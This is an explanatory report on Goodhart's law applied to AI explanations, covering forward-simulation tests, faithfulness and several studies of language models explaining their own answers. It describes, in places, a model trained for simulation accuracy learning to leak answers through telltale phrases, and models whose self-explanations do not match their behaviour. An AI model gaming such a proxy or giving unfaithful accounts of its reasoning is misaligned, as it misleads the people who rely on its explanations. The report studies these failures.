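# Goodhart's law and the optimisation of AI explanations for measured human understanding

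## Explanations, understanding and Goodhart's law

Explainable AI research develops ways to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. A common test of an explanation is forward simulation, in which a person reads the explanation and then tries to predict what the system will do. If readers predict well, the explanation has presumably taught them something about the system. Developers can also make readers' accuracy a target, by selecting explanations that raise it or training a system to write them. Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. Explanations might therefore keep improving readers' predictions while becoming no more useful, or even less useful, for their intended purposes. They might also improve in both respects, since training for a test can teach skills that are useful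 beyond it.

### Kinds of explanation

A bank might use a model to recommend whether to grant or refuse each loan application. A loan officer sees the recommendation next to the application file and makes the final decision. The model is the task model, the system whose behaviour needs explaining, and the bank can attach several kinds of explanation to each recommendation.

An explanation could highlight inputs. An explanation method (any procedure that produces an account of why a system gave an output) estimates how much each entry in the file pushed the model towards refusal, and the officer's screen marks the largest contributors, such as monthly income and time in the current job. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, produce scores of this kind. The highlights mark words in a text and regions in an image.

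The bank could show similar cases instead. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use two kinds, the nearest case that received the same prediction and the nearest case that received a different one. By comparing the file with either, the officer may learn which differences affect the model's prediction.

A rule is more direct, such as "refuse if income is under $3,000 a month and the applicant has held the current job for less than two years". Counterfactual statements are closely related to rules. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a refused applicant that an income above $3,000 would have led to approval.

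Finally, the officer might read a reason written in ordinary language, either a sentence or a paragraph. If the task model is a language model, it can write the reason for its own answer, which makes the text a self-explanation. Written reasons are the least constrained of these forms, because any fluent text can serve as one, whether or not it is connected to the model's computation. The more mechanical methods also have problems. Martens and colleagues point out that running the approximate version of SHAP twice with different random seeds can produce two different sets of "important" inputs.

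The forms also require different reasoning from the reader. In an experiment on the fat content of meals, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared sets of similar plates with lists of recognised ingredients. The plates required inductive reasoning, since participants had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. The ingredient lists required participants to deduce from general facts to the plate in front of them.

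### Four uses for an explanation

The loan officer may want to predict the model's output, for instance to warn an applicant that a request will probably fail. Or the officer may want to know what drove one particular output, because a rejected applicant has asked for the reason. The officer may also want to trust the model to the right degree, accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is usually called appropriate reliance, and accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. The bank presumably cares most about decision quality, which here means lending to people who will repay and turning down people who will not.

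Organisations also have other purposes for explanations. The first that Martens and colleagues list is getting people to accept and adopt an AI system. This differs from appropriate reliance, though the two are easy to confuse. An explanation that makes the officer more willing to accept every recommendation also makes the officer more willing to accept the bad ones.

An explanation can do well on one of these uses and fail on another. Suppose the task model decides by postcode and refuses everyone from certain districts, but the bank tells the officer that it refuses people with low incomes. Of every hundred applicants, fifty come from those districts, and forty-five of them have low incomes. Of the fifty from elsewhere, forty-five have higher incomes. An officer who believes the bank's explanation will predict ninety of the hundred recommendations correctly, so the explanation will do very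 well on a test of forward simulation even though it is false. But the officer won't know why the model refused the five applicants with higher incomes from those districts, whose refusals most needed a second look.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the task model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. If the model refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, "low income" would be a highly plausible but unfaithful explanation, and "postcode" would be a faithful one that the loan officer might well find odd. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, similarly distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the reader's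 preferences, knowledge and habits of thought. Persuasion in this sense need not be sinister, since it includes cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can follow it.

Some of this cutting is unavoidable, because a faithful explanation can be useless for prediction. If a bank gave the officer the hundred largest contributions to a refusal, all correct, the officer could not combine them into a forecast for the next applicant.

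Even a faithful and usable explanation may not change decisions. Suppose the model refuses everyone with under two years in their current job, and the explanation states exactly that rule. The officer can now predict every recommendation and knows the reason for it, but the rule does not show whether recent job-changers default more often. An officer who knows that a large local factory reopened last year can use the rule to spot where the model is likely to be wrong. A colleague without that knowledge may accept the model's mistaken recommendations.

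Guo and colleagues put this point formally. They describe a decision by its possible actions $a$ (grant or refuse), the unknown state of the world $s$ (whether the applicant would repay), and a utility $u(a, s)$ for each combination. Let $R_V$ be the expected utility of an ideal agent who sees the information $V$, knows how that information relates to the state, and picks the best action. If $X$ is the application file, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $Z$ an explanation computed from those two, then

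$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}.$$

The explanation adds nothing for the ideal agent, because it only repackages what the agent already has. Human officers are not ideal agents, and an explanation can still help them get more out of the file than they would have managed alone. But this benefit depends on the reader and the decision, so one cannot read it off from how well the explanation describes the model. (The equation also assumes that the agent sees everything that went into the explanation. An officer who cannot see part of the file might learn something new from it.)

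### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted ways to evaluate explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on the real task. For example, loan officers decide on applications, and the researcher checks whether the explanations help them catch errors. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task, often with lay participants in place of professionals. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as how few inputs a model uses, and treats it as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure.

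Forward simulation with human readers belongs to the middle level. Participants receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The person or program making the prediction is the simulator, and the share of outputs predicted correctly is the simulation accuracy. Simulation accuracy is also a proxy whenever the real aim is something other than prediction.

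Much of forward simulation's appeal is its low cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that lay participants are more numerous than domain experts and charge less. In the loan case, the right answer also arrives late or never, because a loan can take years to go bad and a refused applicant gets no chance to repay. In forward simulation, the researcher can check participants' answers immediately by running the model and comparing.

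Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the literature with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 reported a human study of some kind, about 0.7% of the total. The search probably included papers that never set out to help a human reader, so the figure may overstate the neglect, but the correction would have to be very large for human testing to be common.

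Replacing the human reader with a program makes forward simulation even cheaper. It also moves the test to the level without people, which Doshi-Velez and Kim considered most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy. They also observed that once someone has formalised such a proxy, what remains is an optimisation problem. On their account, people need explanations because an AI system's goals are often incomplete. A clinical system, for example, may optimise for cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. An explanation gives a person a chance to notice what the formal objective left out, but if developers optimise the explanation for another incomplete objective, the same problem recurs in the explanation itself.

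### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart came to his law through work at the Bank of England, which he joined in 1968. Monetarist economists argued that the demand for money was predictable, and the Bank asked Goodhart to check this for Britain. The results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship for both M1, a narrow measure of money, and £M3, a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main indicator. It also used the findings as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending, reasoning that interest rates would be enough to control money growth if the relationship held.

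The controls ended in 1971. Bank lending and broad money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the £M3 relationship broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. The M1 relationship stayed stable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, that most developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and that the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch.

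Goodhart's own account of the British case is more complicated than the law suggests. Critics blamed lax monetary policy for the growth in broad money, but Goodhart attributes much of it to the new regime, in which banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. Such deposits increase broad money without reflecting growth in the wider economy. The Bank had relied on a regularity to justify a change of policy, and the change removed the conditions under which the regularity had held.

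Goodhart put the observation in what he calls a jocular footnote for a conference in Australia in 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's wording is harder to remember but more careful, because it includes the word "tend" and makes plain that there was a regularity to begin with.

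That last condition separates the law from a more ordinary complaint about bad measures. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses that the law concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions of the time, not spurious correlations. His example is the sale of wedding rings, which might well predict the number of births a year or so later. Suppose a government tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings. Couples will marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and ring sales will no longer predict births.

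A measure of explanation quality can likewise be poor from the start or become poor because people optimise it, and the two cases call for different evidence. A researcher can test whether simulation accuracy was ever a good guide to decisions by checking whether untuned explanations that help people predict the model also help them decide. Buçinca and colleagues ran a study of this type, using explanations that they designed in advance and did not train on any score. Participants trusted and preferred the example plates when predicting the AI, but the ingredient lists when making their own decisions with its help. Goodhart's law does not explain this difference, because nobody had optimised the explanations for a measure. The prediction task was a weak guide to what people would trust and prefer in the other setting.

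Showing that optimisation has spoiled a measure requires comparing how well it works at different times, or under weaker and stronger optimisation pressure, meaning how hard somebody selects or trains explanations to score well. Suppose loan officers write notes for one another about the task model, and the notes that best help a colleague predict its decisions also describe it most accurately. The bank then trains a language model to write the notes and rewards it each time a reader predicts correctly. The language model could learn to describe the task model more accurately, or it could learn to put a telltale phrase in every note about an application that the task model will refuse. The second is label leakage, because the note gives away the answer without describing how the task model reached it. The score rises in both cases, but the link between score and accurate description weakens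 only in the second. Even then, simulation accuracy might remain a fair way to compare the notes that officers wrote by hand.

A measure can also become less accurate for reasons that have little to do with people optimising for it. The h-index, a citation measure that universities use in hiring and promotion, may be only partly an example of Goodhart's law. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, found that among highly cited physicists its rank correlation with scientific awards fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. They link the decline to changing authorship patterns, including papers with thousands of authors. Some of that change may be a response to the index, but large experiments need large teams anyway, and the correlation alone cannot show how much each contributed.

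A measure of explanations can also come under pressure without any training. Herman argued in 2017 that publication could create this pressure, because the methods that score best with human evaluators get published and other researchers copy and build on them. If people give higher scores to explanations that match what they already believed, the field will drift towards explanations that confirm readers' beliefs and are less faithful, even if no researcher intends this. Herman made this conditional argument in a position paper, without experimental evidence.

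## How forward simulation is measured

Suppose the bank wants to know whether written explanations help its loan officers predict the task model's recommendations. A researcher runs the task model on a set of applications and hides the recommendations. An officer reads each application, with or without an explanation, and answers "grant" or "refuse". The researcher then counts the answers that match the recommendations.

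### Running the test

An explanation may contain the answer if the officer has to predict the recommendation on the same application it explains. A LIME display, for example, can include the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore kept the explained examples separate from the test examples. Their 32 participants, undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. After that, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again.

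The round without explanations is necessary because people can predict many of a model's outputs unaided. Before seeing any explanation, participants correctly predicted about 63% of outputs for film reviews and 71% for census records, which the model classified by whether a person earned more or less than $50,000. LIME explanations then added 11 percentage points on the census records but only 1 on the reviews. A researcher who had run only the final phase would have seen participants score about 64% on the reviews, and might have credited LIME with accuracy they already had without it.

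The model's accuracy can also distort the score. If a model classifies 90% of reviews correctly, a reader who ignores the model and classifies every review correctly will match it 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal balanced the test items between the model's right and wrong outputs, so this strategy did no better than chance. They also required an answer to every item, because a method that covered only a few easy cases would otherwise have looked better than it was.

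Under these conditions, most of the five methods tested showed no clear benefit. The exceptions were LIME, which helped on the census records, and a method that shows a similar known case, which helped participants predict outputs for altered inputs. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not seem to predict how much it helped them.

### Accuracy, gain and normalised gain

Let $A_0$ be simulation accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ simulation accuracy with it. Simulation gain is the difference between them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible, and call the result normalised simulatability gain:

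$$\text{gain} = A_1 - A_0, \qquad \text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

Suppose the loan officers predict 70 of 100 recommendations correctly without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09. The officers make 30 mistakes without explanations and 21 with them, so the explanations remove 9 of the 30 mistakes, a normalised gain of 0.30. A normalised gain of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative value means readers did better without them.

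The 9 is a net figure, since the explanations might have corrected 15 predictions and made 6 correct ones wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives an example of each effect from a reading-comprehension task. In the first, the simulator, itself a language model, initially guessed a founding date. It then read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which included the observation that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. In the second, the simulator correctly predicted which name the model would give for a suspected killer, but switched to predicting no answer after reading the model's reasoning.

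Normalising can change how models compare. In Mayne and colleagues' results, explanations by Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and by Claude Opus 4.5 both raised predictors' accuracy by about 7.4 points. Without explanations, predictors were right 69% of the time for Qwen and 74% for Claude, so the normalised gains were 24% and 28%. Normalised gains are less reliable when accuracy without explanations is already very high. If predictors start at 98 out of 100, one more correct guess produces a normalised gain of 50%.

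The formula also assumes that perfect prediction is possible, but a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the normalised gain of an ideal predictor that always guessed the model's most likely answer. The result was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

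### Predicting answers to changed inputs

Counterfactual simulation asks the reader to predict the output on a changed version of the explained input. The officer sees one application, the model's recommendation and the explanation, then predicts what the model would recommend if the applicant's income were higher. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally used the term for asking people what would have to change for the model to give a desired output, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still uses it for a task in which people edit an input to flip the prediction. Hase and Bansal supplied the edited inputs themselves because this was easier to scale, and most research on language models has followed them.

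Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to explanations in ordinary language. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The models did not always meet such expectations. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

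For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions. Annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, using common sense to fill gaps, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it implied nothing. Let $C^*$ be the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ the answer that a reader infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of these questions on which the two agree:

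$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}].$$

Generality measures how varied the questions are. With $\alpha(x', x'')$ as the similarity of two questions, it is

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over all pairs in } C^*.$$

The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" would score higher on generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions. A general explanation can still lead readers to wrong predictions. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between an explanation's generality and the accuracy of the predictions readers made from it.

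Precision ranged from 77% for GPT-3.5 to 84% for GPT-4 on yes/no questions that needed several steps of factual reasoning. Chen and colleagues considered this low for questions with only two possible answers. But they did not run the test without explanations, so their figures do not measure how much the explanations added.

Chen and colleagues also compared precision with plausibility, which annotators judged by how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. Each question had four explanations, two from each model, which could support the same answer or rival answers. Among explanations for the same question, the average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, or 0.021 by rank. Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38, so disagreement among raters is unlikely to fully explain the low correlation. The researchers concluded that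 training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make the explanations more predictive. They only compared explanations for the same question, so plausibility and precision might still be related in other ways.

### Eighteen models explaining their own answers

Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison and tested 18 models released in 2025, from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Six of their seven datasets were tables of records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing. For example, a model would read a description of a patient, predict whether the patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. The seventh contained moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

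For the six tables, the changed question was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Editing a single feature can produce impossible people, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after forty. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each of the seven datasets. Five language models acted as predictors. They saw the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicted how the model would answer the changed question, both with and without its explanation.

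Explanations made all 18 models easier to predict. Averaged over the five predictors, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, so the explanations removed about a third of the errors. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. The average normalised gain also varied widely by subject. It was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse.

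These gains might have little to do with self-knowledge, because any sensible discussion of a question could help a predictor. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation relied mostly on her short time at the company, and Claude's on her low salary and junior position, given her age and education. When the question instead described an employee with a higher degree and a longer time at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

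| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the consistent advantage in the first column as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is small, at 2 to 4 percentage points. Explanations by other models produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was available to any capable model that knew the question and the answer. Hong and Roth's reading-comprehension experiment had a similar result. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact predictions by 24 percentage points for its own answers and by an average of 18 points for two other models' answers.

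Some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it, which happened in about 5 to 15% of cases. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and between 6% and 9% for the commercial models. These rates probably include some cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation, because the definition does not exclude them.

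The main example is a version of the trolley problem. A self-driving car with failed brakes can carry on into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to carry on. GPT-5.2 explained that keeping to the current course is generally preferable to swerving, and Claude appealed to a principle against taking active measures that harm others. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, both models chose to swerve. A reader who believed either explanation would have predicted that the model would carry on again. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but two reversals in the same direction are suggestive.

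### Other readers and other questions

Simulation gain depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 percentage points and the two stronger ones about 5, because the stronger ones could already predict more without help. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern on general-knowledge questions, where explanations raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15.

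People gained much less. Hong and Roth gave 28 volunteers a sample of the same kind of questions, and the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct answers in 700, which may well be chance. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points on one set of changed questions and rose by 6 on another, depending on who or what had written them. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

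It is unclear how well a language model can stand in for a human reader. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but they had told everyone to answer only what the explanation implied. Hong and Roth's volunteers, by contrast, had to guess every time, and the language model matched their yes/no predictions in only about 60% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

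The type of question may matter even more. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for strange behaviour in models' replies to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. They collected many such edits and had five simulators predict which ones changed a model's behaviour. Explanations from two Qwen models, which had no special training in explaining themselves, did not improve the simulators' predictions.

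Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' positive result because the tasks were different. This seems plausible. A patient record in the earlier experiment had at most 13 features, and a model could explain its answer by naming the ones that mattered. A long conversation contains far more possible causes, and a model that has just made an odd mistake may be unable to explain it well. The positive result is solid for classification from short descriptions, but it doesn't establish the same gains for open-ended work.

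### The case for simulation scores

Forward simulation compares predictions based on an explanation with what the model does, because researchers usually do not know what caused the model's answer. If the changed questions are well chosen, it is hard for an explanation to pass on eloquence alone. To check that their version of the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

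The test should also remain useful as models improve. Many earlier faithfulness tests plant a misleading hint in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. Mayne and colleagues point out that these tests stop working once models are no longer misled by the hints. Even a very capable model should change its answer when relevant facts change, so there will still be something to predict.

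Helping readers predict the model seems close to a minimum requirement for an explanation. If an officer learns why the model refused one applicant, but this doesn't help with any similar applicant, it is hard to say what the officer has learned. An accurate explanation can still fail to improve prediction, either because the reader could already predict the model perfectly or because the explanation is unreadable, like a printout of all the model's weights. A gain of zero therefore applies only to the readers and questions tested, but it is a good reason to doubt that the explanation informed those readers.

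### What the scores leave out

A high score is weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful than a low score is that it is unhelpful to the reader. Mayne and colleagues treat a normalised gain of 1 as perfect faithfulness, but a false explanation can also predict well, as with the bank that refused people by postcode and blamed low income. Comparing two applications that differ in both postcode and income cannot show which one caused the decision. Using real records avoids impossible applicants but can make the most revealing comparisons rare. A simulator may also score well because the explanation leaks the answer or because the simulator bypasses the explanation altogether. The subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) refers to this second problem.

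The usual scoring cannot reward honest uncertainty. In one dilemma where both outcomes were equally bad, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was entirely faithful, but it did not help a predictor work out which answer the model would give. Mayne and colleagues note that running the model many times and comparing how often it gives each answer could fix this.

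Karvonen and colleagues argue that doing well on the test is not useful in itself, because anyone who can run the model on the changed input has no need to predict its answer. They defend the test as a proxy for cases that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised that it was being evaluated. Success on questions that can be checked makes an explanation method more credible on questions that cannot, but only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. The same limit applies when developers train explanations on these scores, as Chen and colleagues proposed.

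Finally, the score does not depend on whether the model's answers are correct. On the six datasets with known answers, Gemma 3 27B was correct 49.5% of the time on average, no better than a coin toss on yes/no questions. But its explanations produced a normalised gain of 35% across all seven datasets, among the highest of the 18 models. Gemini 3 Pro was correct more often (67%) but had a lower normalised gain (28%). Chen and colleagues found that models were less accurate at choosing which of two replies people preferred than at answering factual questions, but that their explanations were more precise for the preference task. Predictors given Gemma's explanations could foresee about four in five of its answers, but their score did not show which answers a person should reject.

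## Why optimising a proxy can harm the goal

Suppose the bank generates a hundred candidate explanations for each recommendation and shows its officers the one with the highest simulation accuracy in tests. If good explanations tend to score well, this should usually beat picking one at random. But some explanations may score well for other reasons, and choosing the highest score favours those too. Whether this selection helps depends mostly on how large the errors in the score can get and which explanations they favour.

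### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the connection between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional mechanism is mostly luck. Suppose fifty explanations would each let readers predict 80% of the task model's outputs in the long run, and the bank tests each one on a different set of 20 applications. There is a 97% chance that at least one will score 95% or higher by luck. Officers who use the top-scoring explanation will do worse than its test score, but the bank loses nothing by choosing it, since it is as good as the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because selecting for high values of any inexact measure also selects for errors that push the measure up.

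In the extremal mechanism, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. The notes that officers write for one another might run from one to five sentences, and within that range more detail might improve both simulation accuracy and the reader's understanding. If the bank uses a program as the simulator and searches for the highest score, it could get a forty-page list of past decisions that the program can use in full but an officer cannot. Manheim and Garrabrant trace such failures to two causes. The assumed relationship may have been too simple from the start, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind becomes too strong for the gauge that measures it.

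In the causal mechanism, an intervention changes something the score depends on. Readers' predictions depend on the explanation and on what they already know about the task model. The bank could therefore raise simulation accuracy by teaching its test readers the model's habits beforehand. Every explanation would then score higher without being any better. Simulation gain is less vulnerable to this, because the trained readers would also do better without an explanation. An intervention can also change the text itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case from Wahi (2026) in which changing a prompt raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt produced text that mimicked the expected wording, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

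The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own goals. Suppose a vendor supplies the explanations and the bank pays a bonus for high simulation accuracy. The vendor could deliberately add label leakage, using telltale phrases that readers would soon learn to recognise. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

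These mechanisms overlap. A leaking explanation could turn up by accident in a large pool, emerge from training, or be created by a dishonest vendor. The categories help identify what went wrong, but the expected damage depends on the distribution of the errors.

### Normal errors

Let $G$ be the quality of an explanation, meaning how well it serves whatever goal the bank has in mind. Let $M$ be its score and $X$ the error in the score, all on a common scale:

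$$M = G + X.$$

In the simplest version, $G$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The expected quality of an explanation with score $m$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(X)}\, m.$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so a high score overstates quality, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half. With quality measured in standard deviations, the best scorer out of 10 candidates then has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected quality of 1.09. Out of 100 candidates, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. The larger search increases the overstatement but still finds a better explanation on average.

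Selecting explanations by score weakens the correlation between score and quality among those selected, partly because their scores are similar. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with independent normal errors this correlation approaches zero extremely slowly as the selection becomes stricter. Meanwhile, expected quality keeps rising. A researcher who finds that score barely predicts quality among the top few explanations therefore cannot conclude that choosing them was useless.

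Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal case to errors that depend on quality. If $c$ is the covariance of quality and error, expected quality under strict selection grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{Var}(G) + c}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(X) + 2c}.$$

They proved this for cases in which quality varies more than error, where the fraction is always positive. If error varies more and tends to favour bad explanations, the numerator can be negative, but then score and quality are negatively correlated in the original pool, which a researcher could notice before optimising anything. If score and quality are jointly normal and positively correlated in the original pool, more selection always helps, so harm that appears only under strong selection requires a different distribution.

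### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. Power laws are the standard example. With one kind of power law, an error twice as large is sixteen times rarer, whereas under a normal distribution large errors become rare much faster.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed the case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are independent of it. If the errors are exponentially distributed, expected quality rises at first as selection becomes stricter, then levels off. If they follow a power law, expected quality rises and then falls back to the average of the original pool.

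The fall happens because good explanations lose their advantage as the required score rises. To reach a score of 2, an explanation of quality 1 needs an error of at least 1, and one of quality 0 needs an error of at least 2. Under the power law just described, the better explanation is sixteen times as likely to succeed. To reach a score of 100, the two need errors of at least 99 and 100, and the better explanation is only about 4% more likely to succeed. Selection then depends almost entirely on error, so the bank ends up with an almost random explanation that has a very high score.

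A high initial correlation between score and quality gives little protection in this setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can already be counterproductive. With 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and taking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume bounded quality and power-law errors, so they do not apply to proxies in general. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, the very highest scores come mostly from exceptional explanations, and the score identifies them very well.

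Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes of ever stricter selection into four classes.

| Class | Correlation of score and quality among top scorers | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

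El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" slightly differently from the table. They call an effect strong if score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scorers, which happens with independent power-law errors. In the table, that case is weak because quality returns to average but goes no lower.

Quality can fall below average if the errors favour bad explanations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but heavier tails at lower levels. Expected quality then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case, also with larger errors for worse explanations, in which lighter-tailed errors make quality fall to its minimum faster. Tail weight alone is therefore not a reliable measure of the danger.

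Heavy-tailed error may not be the main concern for explanations. Simulation accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and a bounded score cannot have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense unless quality is unbounded. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, point out that bounding a score prevents the most extreme failures, in which the score grows without limit while the goal gains nothing. They also prove that light-tailed errors independent of quality cause no such failure, but consider independence unlikely in practice. In one of their examples, put in this report's terms, only explanations of middling quality have noisy scores, and the rest have exact ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality and no tail is heavy, yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from middling explanations.

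### A pool with a few leaks

Explanations that leak the answer show how a score's error can depend on quality. Suppose 99% of candidate explanations are genuine. Their quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their scores equal their quality. The other 1% leak the answer. They score 5, which almost no genuine explanation can match, but their quality is −2, worse than about 98% of the genuine ones. Across the whole pool, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.79.

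The bank draws $n$ candidates and keeps the top scorer. If none of them leaks, which has a probability of $0.99^n$, the winner is the best of $n$ genuine explanations. Let $a_n$ be its expected quality. If at least one leaks, a leak almost certainly wins. The expected quality of the winner is therefore very close to

$$0.99^n a_n - 2\,(1 - 0.99^n).$$

| Candidates | Chance of at least one leak | Expected score of winner | Expected quality of winner |
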